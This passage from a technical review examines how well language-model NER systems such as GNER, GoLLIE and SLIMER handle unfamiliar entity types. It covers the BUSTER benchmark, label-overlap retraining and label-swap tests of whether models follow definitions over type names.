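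### Retraining language models without the overlap

Zamai and colleagues ran a similar test on large language models. They retrained GNER and GoLLIE on SLIMER's filtered data, starting from the same base model as SLIMER, a 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA 2. All three then had 7% label overlap with the usual tests. GoLLIE needed only five examples of each type, and SLIMER needed five plus an equal number of queries for absent types. GNER needed 50 examples per type to train properly.

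The researchers also wanted a test with no overlap, so they used BUSTER, a collection of 3,779 documents about company acquisitions taken from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Zugarini, Zamai and colleagues, *BUSTER*, 2024). The documents average about 700 words. One of the six types is ANNUAL_REVENUES, and the other five are roles a company can have in a deal, such as BUYING_COMPANY, ACQUIRED_COMPANY and LEGAL_CONSULTING_COMPANY. The same company may be the buyer in one document and the target in another, so a model can't choose the right type from the company's name alone.

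People also find this difficult. Two annotators labelled some of the documents independently, and scoring one annotator's labels against the other's would give an F1 of about 76. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, reached 72.3 after training on BUSTER itself. The table compares the retrained models with the versions their developers released.

| Model | Average on CrossNER and MIT | BUSTER |
|---|---|---|
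| GNER, released 7B version | 66.1 | 23.6 |
| GNER, retrained on LLaMA 2 | 48.2 | 14.4 |
| GoLLIE, released 7B version | 58.4 | 27.7 |
| GoLLIE, retrained on its original base model | 57.1 | 14.5 |
| GoLLIE, retrained on LLaMA 2 | 53.2 | 15.2 |
| UniversalNER, Pile-NER only | 53.4 | 34.8 |
| SLIMER | 54.0 | 45.3 |

GNER's score fell 18 points on the usual tests, from well ahead of SLIMER's to 6 points behind. Its largest drop, 31 points, was on MIT Movie, and the filtered training data contains none of that set's types. This fits the idea that much of GNER's original lead came from training on the test types.

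Missing overlap can't explain the whole 18-point fall, however. GNER also lost 9 points on BUSTER, although neither version had seen BUSTER's types. Something else about the retraining must have hurt it, most likely the smaller and less varied training data. If this also lowered GNER's scores by 9 points on the usual tests, the missing overlap would account for about half of the fall there. This estimate is rough because BUSTER is so different from the usual tests.

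The change of base model probably mattered less. The released GNER started from the first LLaMA and the retrained one from LLaMA 2, which is newer and should not be worse. Zamai and colleagues report that UniversalNER's developers tried the same switch and saw no significant improvement.

The base model did affect GoLLIE's accuracy. GoLLIE's prompts present entity types as Python code, and its developers chose a version of LLaMA with extra training on code. Zamai and colleagues retrained GoLLIE on both that model and LLaMA 2, which separates the effect of the new training data from that of the base model. On the usual tests, GoLLIE's score fell by about 1 point with the new training data and by another 4 with the switch to LLaMA 2. GoLLIE's original overlap was only 22%, so the new data could be expected to lower its score less than GNER's.

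The pattern was reversed on BUSTER. GoLLIE's score fell from 27.7 to 14.5 with the new training data, then barely changed when its code-trained base model was replaced with LLaMA 2. The change of base model therefore does not explain why GoLLIE scored 30 points below SLIMER.

GNER was also at a disadvantage on BUSTER because it can process only about 150 words at a time, compared with 900 for most of the other models. A typical document had to be cut into about five pieces, and the sentence that identifies the buyer may be in a different piece from the company's name. This probably explains only part of the low score. BUSTER's annotators were told to judge each sentence on its own, so the evidence for a label should usually be close by. RoBERTa also read the documents in pieces, though longer ones, and did slightly better than a model that could read up to 4,096 tokens at once. GoLLIE didn't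 need the documents cut and still scored only 15.2.

The prompt format may be more important. SLIMER and UniversalNER receive one entity type per prompt and have the highest BUSTER scores in the table, while GNER and GoLLIE receive a list of types. SLIMER still scored 40.4 without its definitions and guidelines, so these additions account for a small part of its lead. The BUSTER scores may therefore reflect the prompt format as much as the models' ability to handle new types.

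All four creators of BUSTER are among SLIMER's five authors, who chose the benchmark and the training data and adapted the competing systems to both. Because 391 types are too many to list in one prompt, they gave GNER and GoLLIE random selections of ten during training. SLIMER's definition of BUYING_COMPANY also requires the role to be clear from the sentence, the same rule BUSTER's annotators followed. GoLLIE received the same definitions, but GNER received none. An independent group might have found a smaller difference, so the 30-point lead on BUSTER needs more caution than GNER's fall on the usual tests, where SLIMER's authors had no part in making the data.

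BUSTER changes the entity types, the subject and the length of the text at once. The Italian experiments by Zamai and colleagues separate the effect of new types from the effect of new text more cleanly. They trained models on news with only three entity types. GNER and SLIMER again shared a base model, this time an Italian version of LLaMA 3.

| Test | GNER | SLIMER-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of news, same types | 90.3 | 85.8 |
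| Fiction, same types | 88.9 | 82.5 |
| Political speeches, same types | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| Similar text, 11 new types | 1.2 | 54.7 |

GNER's score fell by at most 8 points on new kinds of text, but it fell almost to zero on new types. With only three types in training, GNER probably learned to tag those three and ignore the list of types in the prompt. SLIMER-IT did much better on new types, and even a version without definitions scored 30.9. Training on three types is an extreme case, and a model trained on thousands would be unlikely to fail so completely. But the result shows that a model can score close to 90 on unfamiliar text and still be unable to find a type it was not trained on.

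In the same Italian test, some models did poorly even on types they had seen in training. Zamai and colleagues tried three ready-made models, two specialized for Italian and one multilingual, whose training data covered up to 97,000 types, including all 11 in the test. They scored between 12.8 and 17.4, at least 37 points below SLIMER-IT, which had never seen the 11 types. The three models were weak on these Italian texts in general, scoring only 32 to 49 on fiction and speeches with the three most familiar types.

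## Do models read the definition or go by the type name?

A familiar type name can mean something different in a new dataset, as TITLE does in MIT Movie. A definition in the prompt can state the new meaning, but it has to override the one the model learned in pretraining, and often in NER training as well. If it doesn't, the model will keep marking what it learned to mark, however good the definition is.

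### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

The type name and the definition usually lead to the same answer, so high accuracy does not show that a model used the definition. If a prompt defines LOCATION as "a named place, such as a city", a model will label Baghdad correctly whether or not it reads the definition. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) raises this problem for a related task, sorting reports of political events into categories. Adding explanations and coding rules to the category names improved scores, but the paper warns that a high score does not establish that a model applies the rules.

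A counterfactual test separates the two possibilities by making the name and the definition disagree. Suppose a prompt asks for three types but attaches each definition to the wrong name:

- PERSON: a named place, such as a city
- ORGANIZATION: a named human being
- LOCATION: a named company, agency or institution

The two ways of answering now give different results for "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad."

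| Mention | Answer by type name | Answer by definition |
|---|---|---|
| U.N. | ORGANIZATION | LOCATION |
| Ekeus | PERSON | ORGANIZATION |
| Baghdad | LOCATION | PERSON |

A model that goes by the names gets all three right when scored against the dataset's original labels, while a model that follows the definitions gets none. A lower score after the swap can therefore mean either that the model read the definitions or that the contradiction confused it. A confused model might label Baghdad ORGANIZATION, which fits neither the name nor the definition. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to count how often the answers match the new definitions as well as the original labels.

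Two common variations are to replace the type names with nonsense words or symbols, so that only the definitions carry information, and to keep each definition with its own name but make the definition false.

### An early test with larger and smaller models

In *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?*, Fonseca and Cohen (2023) asked six models to classify 500 sentences from chemistry papers, with labels such as BACKGROUND, METHOD and CONCLUSION, and 540 from company reports, with labels for different kinds of capital. The prompts contained definitions but no worked examples.

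Correct definitions helped a little. Without them, average accuracy fell by 3.7% on the scientific sentences and 8.2% on the financial ones. When the researchers shuffled the definitions, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 scored about the same as before, so they had mostly gone by the names. The scores of the 70-billion-parameter version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell, which suggests that these models changed their answers to fit the definitions. Falcon-180B behaved like the small Llama models, so a large model does not necessarily follow the definitions.

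Fonseca and Cohen also varied the number of wrong definitions in the prompt. For GPT-3.5, the correlation between that number and accuracy on the scientific sentences was −0.73, so accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number rose. For the smallest Llama model, the correlation was only −0.10.

Even GPT-3.5 followed some changed definitions much more often than others. It followed the definition of RESULT about half the time when it appeared under the name BACKGROUND, but only about 7% of the time when it appeared under CONCLUSION. The researchers suspected that this was because CONCLUSION is closer in meaning to RESULT. If so, this is a problem for NER, where the learned and intended meanings of a type are often close.

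Nonsense names caused fewer errors. When given labels such as "Snizzlewump" with the correct definitions, the largest models did about as well as with the real names. They could apply a definition when the name had no meaning that conflicted with it.

### Two later studies that seem to disagree

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, LLaMA-3, Phi-3 and Mistral-7B on four classification tasks. One was to decide whether a statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the others covered mental health posts, hate speech and fact-checking. The researchers tried every possible way of pairing the definitions with the labels and measured agreement with the original labels on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than guessing.

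| Model | Task | Correct definitions | Swapped definitions, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Statement pairs | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | Mental health | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | Hate speech | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Phi-3 | Mental health | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | Statement pairs | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | Hate speech | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude from these drops that models generally prioritize explicit definitions over learned patterns when the two conflict. Elsewhere in the paper, they write more cautiously that models often fall back on what they have learned, particularly in general tasks.

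The results fit the cautious version better. Three definitions can be attached to three labels in six ways. If a model always followed the definitions, its agreement with the original labels would average about zero across all six, provided the labels were equally common, as they were in GPT-4's sample. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct arrangement, so the other five would have to average about −0.17. They averaged 0.74, so GPT-4 mostly kept to the original meanings. On the mental health posts its score halved, so the definitions had more influence there, though some of that drop may be due to confusion.

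False definitions sometimes had a stronger effect. In one, "contradiction" meant that the second statement must be true if the first is. LLaMA-3's score on the statement pairs fell from 0.36 with correct definitions to 0.08 with false ones, while Phi-3's barely changed, from 0.23 to 0.22. GPT-4's response pointed out the inconsistency and gave no answer.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, counted how often answers matched the label's name and how often they matched the definition given for it. They used three collections of political text: news reports of US protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. In each test, they moved every definition to a different label. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, averaged over ten rearrangements with 1,000 texts per collection.

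| Collection | Labels | Matched the definition | Matched the original label | Matched neither | Definition matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% | 2.0% |

The last column shows what a model would score by picking labels at random. Mistral-7B matched the definitions about as often as that, but they still affected its answers. On the reports from Pakistan, two thirds of its answers fitted neither meaning, so the wrong definitions often led it to abandon the original label without choosing the new one.

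A smaller check on 200 texts per collection included Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times the size. It followed the definitions in 24.5% of cases for both the protest and Pakistan reports, but never for the manifestos. It still chose the original label at least about twice as often as the new one.

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each collection's ordinary labels and repeated the test. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

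| Collection | Mistral: definition | Mistral: original label | Llama: definition | Llama: original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | −3.9 | +10.8 | −3.0 | +9.9 |
| Violence in Pakistan | −0.2 | +29.4 | +1.2 | +19.0 |
| Party manifestos | −0.1 | +7.8 | +2.0 | +4.6 |

Fine-tuning made the models more likely to follow the label's original meaning in all six cases. It made them more likely to follow a new definition in only one, Llama on the manifestos, and that increase was smaller than the one for the original meaning. The other two apparent changes for the reports from Pakistan, and Mistral's for the manifestos, are small enough to be chance. Accuracy with the correct definitions still improved in every case, so someone looking only at the usual scores would not have noticed a problem.

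This is to be expected from ordinary fine-tuning, including most NER fine-tuning. The same kind of text always has the same label, so the model can learn that link directly, with little need for a definition.

Labelled examples in the prompt were much more effective than definitions. When Mishra and colleagues reassigned every definition but gave Mistral examples with the original labels, its F1 against the new labels was only about 0.02. When they relabelled the same examples to agree with the definitions, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. This shows that the model could produce the new labels, but it may have done so largely by copying them from the examples, which were chosen for their similarity to the text being labelled.

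### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers interpret a drop in score. Mohammadi and colleagues treat it as a sign that a model relies on the definitions, while Mishra and colleagues check whether the answers match the new definitions. In both studies, a version of Mistral-7B mostly failed to follow swapped definitions. Its score on the statement pairs fell by only 0.03.

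The manipulations also differ. With three labels, three of the five wrong arrangements leave one label with its correct definition, so they are milder than moving every definition. A false definition, however, can lower accuracy even when the model doesn't follow it. LLaMA-3's strong reaction to false definitions shows that some of their content affected its output, but not that it could have applied a coherent new meaning.

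Differences between tasks and models explain some of the rest. Swapping definitions affected GPT-4, the strongest model in the earlier study, more on the specialized tasks than on the statement pairs, perhaps because it had learned the meanings of the specialized labels less firmly. The political collections have more labels, up to 49, and some of those labels have informative everyday names such as "rally" and "march". Mishra and colleagues suggest that these names may explain why the models kept to the original labels so often in the protest reports.

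A model that fails any of these tests may still be able to follow definitions. A person who read that PERSON means "a named place" might assume a mistake and use the ordinary meaning, and the model may be doing the same. GPT-4's refusal to answer suggests that something like this can happen.

### What newer models do with a stated meaning

Tests of newer models support part of that objection. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, used 1,244 multiple-choice questions in which the prompt explicitly gives a word a new meaning. GPT-5.6-terra followed the new meaning on 95.0% of them and GPT-6-astra on 99.8%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on 63.0%. Without the definition, the two GPT models used the word's ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the definition changed their answers.

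The best current models can therefore override a word's familiar meaning when clearly instructed to. Most instruction-tuned NER systems are built on smaller, older open models, and there is no reason to assume these can do the same.

Applying a definition in a real document is harder than accepting a new meaning in a short question. Wu and Xiao also tested GPT-5.6-terra on 1,500 questions about terms in commercial contracts. One contract, for example, uses "Trademarks" only for the names in an attached list. Adding the contract's definition raised accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. It corrected 163 of the 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some of the remaining errors are not failures to apply a definition, because the answer key, which another model drafted, contains some mistakes, and some definitions refer to parts of the contract that the model was not given.

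The same study shows how much a familiar word can mislead a model when no definition is available. The researchers invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and asked models about the undefined terms.

| Kind of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash, errors | GPT-6-astra, errors |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

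Both models made more mistakes with familiar words used in a new sense than with words they had never seen. Similarly, a test entity type whose name appears in the training data with another meaning may be harder than one whose name is new.

### What carries over to entity recognition

In all of these tests, the model chooses a label or an answer and does not have to find spans. But a definition can also affect which words count as a mention. Sainz and colleagues point out that pronouns such as "he" count as PERSON in one well-known news dataset but not in the 2003 contest data. The classification tests don't measure whether a model would follow a definition on which words to count.

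The label-swap result should carry over to the choice between entity types, since that is also a choice between labels. But the conflict between a type's name and its definition is usually milder in real datasets than in a swap. A real dataset is more likely to define PERSON as everyone except politicians than as a place. Mishra and colleagues caution that their test moves existing categories between labels and does not examine new boundaries like this. Models could accept a small change more easily because it is plausible, or miss it more easily because the old meaning still fits most cases.

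In *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) gave GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, ten labelled sentences from the 2003 news data and had it tag new ones. Its NER score fell by 65.9% when they shuffled the type names in the examples, but by only 30.5% when they replaced the names with arbitrary numbers. In the shuffled condition, which also covered parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, 61.4% of the mistakes came from giving the word its true label, which means the model followed the name's usual meaning instead of the examples. The prompts contained no definitions, so the experiment shows how strongly names influence the model but not how well a definition can counteract that influence.

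In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) replaced the four type names in the news data with the letters A to D and explained each letter in the prompt. The models had not been fine-tuned for the task but were given a few examples. The researchers conclude that the models' ability does not come merely from memorized links between entities and labels. They also found that models tend to choose wrong types, which they attribute to a mismatch between the models' knowledge and the datasets' detailed guidelines.

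### Political parties and scientists

GoLLIE was trained to follow guidelines, but it can still use a label as it learned to in training when the prompt defines a more specific type. CrossNER's politics set has a separate type for political parties, which GoLLIE's prompt described as organizations that compete in a country's elections, but the model often labelled parties as ORGANIZATION. Sainz and colleagues attribute this to its fine-tuning data, much of which is news. Parties are common in news, but none of the fine-tuning datasets has a type for them, and the annotators labelled them as organizations.

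The guideline still had some effect on POLITICAL PARTY, where F1 was 34.9, compared with 11.2 for a version of the model trained and tested without guidelines. Guidelines also raised F1 for WRITER from 4.2 to 65.1, but for SCIENTIST only from 2.1 to 5.8, because the model kept labelling scientists as PERSON. Both guidelines describe a kind of person, so it is unclear why the one for WRITER worked so much better.

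These errors look like the effect Mishra and colleagues found, in which fine-tuning strengthens an existing meaning. But they do not prove that the model ignored the guideline. A political party is an organization and a scientist is a person, so two of the types in the prompt can fit the same mention. A model could read both definitions and still choose the broader type. Sainz and colleagues suggest that teaching the model an explicit rule, such as always choosing the most specific type, might help. A swap test on GoLLIE would better show whether it reads the definitions.

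The researchers had also tried to reduce the model's dependence on names by replacing some of them with placeholders such as LABEL_1 during training. The average score on unfamiliar datasets was 55.3 with the placeholders and 54.6 without them, a difference small enough to be chance. Hiding a name during training may not help much if the prompt includes the familiar name at test time.

### GPT-4 and clearer type names

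Type names also matter to models that have had no special NER training. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the datasets' original type names instead of clearer ones chosen by human experts, its average score was 7 points lower in English and 4.9 points lower in Chinese (50.6 instead of 55.5). The texts and correct answers were the same, so the difference came only from the wording of the names.

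A clear name works partly as a short definition. "Operating hours", one of the new names for the restaurant queries, is more specific than "hours". Another, "person->others", indicates that some people belong under a different type. The experts compared the datasets' annotations before choosing the names, so the names also carried some information about the annotation rules. Because the prompts listed the types without separate definitions, the experiment shows that GPT-4 depends on the name when it has little other information, but not that it would prefer the name to a definition. It does suggest that changing a misleading name may be safer than adding a definition that contradicts it.

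### A diagnosis without a direct test

Cai and colleagues state the problem most explicitly for NER in their work on SAM-NER, the 2026 system tested on CrossNER. They argue that the definitions of unfamiliar types often do not match how a language model organizes meanings internally, so asking the model to go straight from a mention to a narrow new type causes systematic errors. Their system assigns a broad type first and then uses definitions to narrow it down.

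Their evidence is indirect. When they removed the narrowing step and retrained the classifier to predict the final types itself, F1 fell by 4.5 points on politics and by 9.7 to 12.6 points on the other four subjects. They attribute this to the mismatch in meanings. But the change also removed the definitions and a second model's judgement, and it gave the classifier a harder task with many more types. Any of these could have lowered the score. The experiment shows that the narrowing step helps this system, but it does not measure how the model interprets a type. Changing only the definitions in that step would be a more direct test.

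## Training models to follow definitions and guidelines

Ordinary fine-tuning does little to teach a model to use definitions, so researchers have tried adding definitions to the training prompts and making the type names less reliable. This usually raises accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, although some of the gain comes from labelled examples that went into the definitions.

### How GoLLIE presents an entity type

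For GoLLIE, Sainz and colleagues write the whole task as Python code. Each entity type is a class, which in Python is a template for one kind of object. The definition goes into the class's docstring, where programmers describe what their code does, and example mentions follow in a comment. After the classes comes the passage. A simplified prompt for the sentence about Ekeus, with the correct answer at the end, could look like this:

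```python
class Person(Entity):
    """A named human being. Do not mark pronouns or job titles."""
    span: str  # Such as: "Marie Curie", "Kofi Annan"

class Location(Entity):
    """A named place, such as a city, country or river."""
    span: str  # Such as: "Nairobi", "Peru", "Danube"

text = "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad."

result = [
    Person(span="Ekeus"),
    Location(span="Baghdad"),
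]
```

The prompt ends at "result =", and the model writes the rest. A program can read the answer by running it as code.

A model trained this way could still do well by recognizing which dataset a passage comes from and recalling that dataset's rules. To make this harder, Sainz and colleagues added five kinds of noise to the training prompts:

- **Shuffling:** the types appear in random order.
- **Dropping:** some types disappear from both the prompt and the correct answer, so the model learns to mark only the types in the prompt.
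- **Paraphrasing:** another language model rewords the definitions.
- **Sampling:** the comment shows five example mentions from a pool of ten.
- **Masking:** placeholders replace some type names.

They also trained only a small set of added weights, about 0.5% of the total, and left the base model's weights unchanged. In an early test with Llama 2, they compared this with training all the weights. After three passes through the data, the fully trained model scored 84.8 on the 2003 news data, which it had been trained on, but only 3.5 on HarveyNER and 0.2 on FabNER, which were new to it. The model with the small set of trained weights scored 93.1, 35.3 and 16.2 on the same three datasets. The researchers suspect that the fully trained model had memorized its training data. On the restaurant queries, however, full training did better, scoring 46.7 against 39.1.

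### No gain on familiar datasets, a large one on new ones

To measure the effect of the guidelines, Sainz and colleagues trained a baseline from the same base model on the same datasets, but with only the type names in the prompt. On the test splits of the training datasets, the baseline averaged 73.3 and GoLLIE 73.0. On datasets held out of training, the baseline averaged 42.3 and GoLLIE 55.3.

This pattern is expected. A model trained on thousands of labelled sentences from a dataset can learn from them whether pronouns count as PERSON, so a written rule adds little. On a new dataset, the baseline has only the type name to go by. The equal scores on familiar data also show why the noise seemed necessary, since a model could have ignored the guidelines there and scored just as well.

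The averages include four tests about events, such as cyberattacks. On the 13 NER datasets alone, the average rises by 15 points, from 41.4 to 56.6, compared with 6 points on the event tests. On the seven usual test sets, the average rises from 39.7 to 58.4. Guidelines helped on every NER dataset except E3C, a set of clinical texts whose single entity type had also occurred in training.

### Definitions and example mentions

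The researchers then removed one component at a time and retrained the model.

| Version of GoLLIE-7B | Average on held-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Complete | 55.3 |
| Without shuffling | 55.9 |
| Without paraphrasing | 54.8 |
| Without masking | 54.6 |
| Without dropping types | 54.0 |
| Without example mentions | 49.9 |
| Type names only (baseline) | 42.3 |

Removing the example mentions lowered the score by 5.4 points, far more than removing any kind of noise did. Dropping types gave a small improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the measures against memorization (shuffling, paraphrasing and masking) made no significant difference.

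Without example mentions, the model still scored 7.6 points above the baseline. The noise seems to add little by itself, so most of those points probably come from the definitions. That would make the definitions somewhat more valuable than the example mentions. But the two are hard to separate, because some definitions contain examples. The definition of PROGRAMMING LANGUAGE, for instance, mentions Java and Python, which would have stayed in the prompt. The ablation also has no version with example mentions but without definitions, and such a version might have kept much of the gain.

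The effect varied widely between types.

| Test set | Type | Guideline in brief | F1, names only | F1, GoLLIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Movie | TRAILER | Short promotional video or preview of a film | 0.0 | 76.4 |
| MultiNERD | MEDIA | Titles of films, books, songs and albums, among others | 13.6 | 69.1 |
| CrossNER AI | TASK | Research problem within a field of AI | 2.7 | 63.9 |
| CrossNER Literature | WRITER | Person who creates literary works | 4.2 | 65.1 |
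| CrossNER Literature | PERSON | Person who is not a writer | 33.5 | 49.4 |
| CrossNER Science | SCIENTIST | Person with expert knowledge of a natural science | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| CrossNER Science | PERSON | Person who is not a scientist | 46.1 | 45.9 |

TRAILER, MEDIA and TASK are ambiguous names. A trailer can be a vehicle, and a task can be almost any piece of work, so a definition adds information the name lacks. Guidelines helped little with SCIENTIST. They also helped little with TIME and PLOT, partly because of how annotators had used those labels.

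### Seen and unseen types

Some types in the held-out datasets also occurred in GoLLIE's training data. Sainz and colleagues scored these separately from the unseen types. They also counted a type as seen if the training data had a close equivalent, such as the geopolitical entity type for COUNTRY.

| Model | Seen types | Unseen types | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type names only, 7B | 41.2 | 31.6 | 9.6 |
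| GoLLIE, 7B | 54.6 | 47.5 | 7.1 |
| GoLLIE, 13B | 54.2 | 48.0 | 6.2 |
| GoLLIE, 34B | 54.7 | 51.4 | 3.3 |

Guidelines helped with both seen and unseen types, and slightly more with unseen ones. Larger models did better only on unseen types, so the gap between seen and unseen types was less than half as large in the largest version as in the smallest. Larger models may contain more information about unusual types or use their definitions better.

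However, much of the gap between seen and unseen types comes from one dataset, WikiEvents, where GoLLIE-7B scored 81.5 on seen types and 0.0 on the four unseen ones, which include BODY PART and SIDE OF CONFLICT. Without the WikiEvents NER scores, GoLLIE-7B's gap shrinks from 7 points to about 1, and the 34-billion-parameter version scores about 3 points higher on unseen types than on seen ones.

GoLLIE-7B also scored higher on unseen types than on seen ones in six of the seven usual test sets. In the music set, it averaged 74.9 on unseen types such as ALBUM and BAND but 53.7 on seen types such as PERSON and EVENT. CrossNER's seen types include the catch-all "miscellaneous" class, and some others follow different rules than they did in training.

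### SLIMER's shorter training and longer instructions

SLIMER's prompts are in ordinary English, and each covers one entity type. The prompt gives a one-sentence definition of the type, then guidelines that describe difficult cases and what to leave out. Zamai and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write the definitions and guidelines because their 391 training types would have been hard to describe by hand. The training set has only 3,910 examples, ten for each type.

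The researchers trained SLIMER three times with definitions and guidelines and three times without. The table gives the average F1 ± the standard deviation, which measures how much the runs differed.

| Test | Type names only | With definitions and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| CrossNER and MIT | 51.3 ± 2.0 | 54.0 ± 0.5 |
| BUSTER | 40.4 ± 5.1 | 45.3 ± 1.0 |

The instructions raised the scores by 2.7 and 4.9 points and made the results more consistent. Without them, the model needed more training data to do as well. The gain on BUSTER is uncertain because it is no larger than the standard deviation of the scores in runs without instructions.

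GoLLIE's guidelines raised its score by almost 19 points on the same CrossNER and MIT sets, while SLIMER's raised its score by 2.7. One likely reason is that SLIMER had a stronger baseline, 51.3 compared with GoLLIE's 39.7. GoLLIE's training data covers at most 40 entity types, by Zamai and colleagues' count. SLIMER was trained on 391, which may have made it better at interpreting unfamiliar names, so definitions would help it less. Another difference is that GoLLIE's prompts contain a separate list of example mentions for each type.

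The guidelines helped most for entity types with an unusual scope. In the politics set, where the guideline for PERSON excludes politicians, F1 for that type rose from 53.9 to 71.5. F1 for TRAILER rose from 23.4 to 58.6.

F1 fell for other types, from 33.4 to 28.2 for AMENITY in the restaurant queries and from 20.4 to 6.0 for PRODUCT in the AI set. The AMENITY guideline excludes abstract concepts such as "ambiance" but gives "steampunk flavored" and "upscale place" as examples of amenities. Zamai and colleagues suspect that some guidelines were too strict, so the model made fewer wrong predictions but missed more entities.

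They also kept TITLE in the training data, where it meant titles of nobility, and then tested the model on film titles. The instructions raised F1 only from 31.4 to 33.0. The researchers think the base model could already work out the right meaning from context. But the score was still low with the new definition in the prompt, so the definition may also have failed to override what the model had learned.

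### How far these tests are zero-shot

Zamai and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three labelled examples of each type, drawn at random from the dataset in question, and had it write the instructions. For the test types, SLIMER's prompts therefore contain information from labelled examples in the target dataset. Zamai and colleagues acknowledge that such examples might not exist for a new type, but point out that preparing three examples may be easier than writing detailed guidelines.

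GoLLIE's prompts have a similar problem. When a dataset's guidelines had no example mentions, Sainz and colleagues chose some by hand or took frequent ones from the training part of the dataset, even for datasets they used only for testing. Frequent mentions in the training part are likely to appear in the test part too, so the prompts may have contained some of the answers. When a dataset had no public guidelines, experts wrote them after looking at its development part, a separate set of labelled sentences that researchers use to check a system before the final test.

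The tests are zero-shot in the sense that neither model was trained on the target datasets, but the models' prompts did include a few labelled examples. Both baselines received only type names, so the gains combine the effect of the explanations with that of the examples. A fairer baseline would have had the same examples in its prompt.

An experiment in *OPENBIONER* (Cocchieri, Frisoni and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much the examples help. OpenBioNER is a small encoder for biomedical text, with 110 million parameters. Because it is an encoder, it scores each word of a sentence against a description of the type instead of writing out an answer. The researchers tested it on five rare types with two sets of descriptions. One set came from UMLS, a large medical reference vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the other after it was given five labelled training sentences for each type.

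| Type | F1, UMLS description | F1, description based on labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 30 | 59 |
| Body substance | 19 | 45 |
| Body system | 16 | 30 |
| Food | 38 | 47 |
| Professional group | 23 | 52 |

The average rose from 25 to 47, a larger gain than either GoLLIE or SLIMER got from adding instructions. Some of the gain may come from a match in style, because Llama also wrote the descriptions in OpenBioNER's training data. An older encoder trained on UMLS descriptions gained only about 5 points from the new descriptions, and its score for body substances fell from 33 to 10. A description therefore seems to work best when it reflects how the annotators used the label and resembles those the model was trained on.

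### When definitions replaced the names

Training on definitions does not always help. Zhou and colleagues made a second version of UniversalNER's training data by asking GPT-3.5 to define each entity's type in a short sentence instead of naming it. The model trained on these definitions scored 11.8 points lower on average than the one trained on type names.

The researchers suggest this happened because the test datasets use words or short phrases as labels, while the model was trained with whole sentences. GoLLIE and SLIMER avoid this mismatch because their prompts normally contain both a name and a definition in training and testing.

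A second problem, according to Zamai and colleagues, is that the same type could have a different definition every time, because GPT-3.5 wrote each definition while annotating a passage. The data contains 353,092 distinct definitions, or about seven per passage, compared with 13,020 type names in the original version. The model therefore can't have seen many of these definitions often.

The definition version's disadvantage also depended on the test. Zamai and colleagues found that it scored 45.0 on CrossNER and MIT, 8.4 points below the name version. On BUSTER it scored 33.6, only 1.2 points below. The names of BUSTER's entity types do not appear in Pile-NER, so the name version could not benefit from having trained on them.

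The definition version's one apparent advantage was that it coped better with rewording. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a type name with another of similar meaning, the name version sometimes missed entities that the definition version still found. They give a single example of this and do not measure how often it happens. They also suggest that definitions could help with rarer types, which would fit the small difference on BUSTER.

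### Encoders trained on descriptions

ZeroNER, the BERT-based encoder that matched the best GLiNER model without overlapping types, also learns from descriptions alone. Unlike the definition version of UniversalNER, it receives descriptions in testing as well. Cocchieri and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B annotate passages from the Pile and then grade its own annotations, which left about 92,000 sentences with 5,731 types. Llama then wrote a separate description of each type for each of the three subjects in which it was most common. For example, a "facility" is a place that handles food in one description and a place that provides healthcare in another. Each type therefore had a stable set of descriptions, and ZeroNER's good results suggest that a model can learn from consistent descriptions without names if the tests use the same format.

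In the same paper, Cocchieri and colleagues tested six open general-purpose language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that had no NER training, first with type names alone and then with descriptions added. Descriptions raised each model's average score across the three benchmarks by 2 to 9 points. The table shows the six models' average F1 on each benchmark, with every entity type weighted equally.

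| Benchmark | Source of the descriptions | Type names only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text (OntoNotes) | Annotation guidelines | 22 | 33 |
| Indian court judgments | Annotation guidelines | 27 | 30 |
| Biomedical abstracts | UMLS | 24 | 25 |

Descriptions from the dataset's own guidelines produced the largest gain, 11 points, while general medical descriptions from UMLS made almost no difference. This agrees with the OpenBioNER experiment, though the benchmarks differ in other ways too. Sainz and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models could not follow annotation guidelines without special training, but by 2025 even fairly small general models could benefit from such guidelines.

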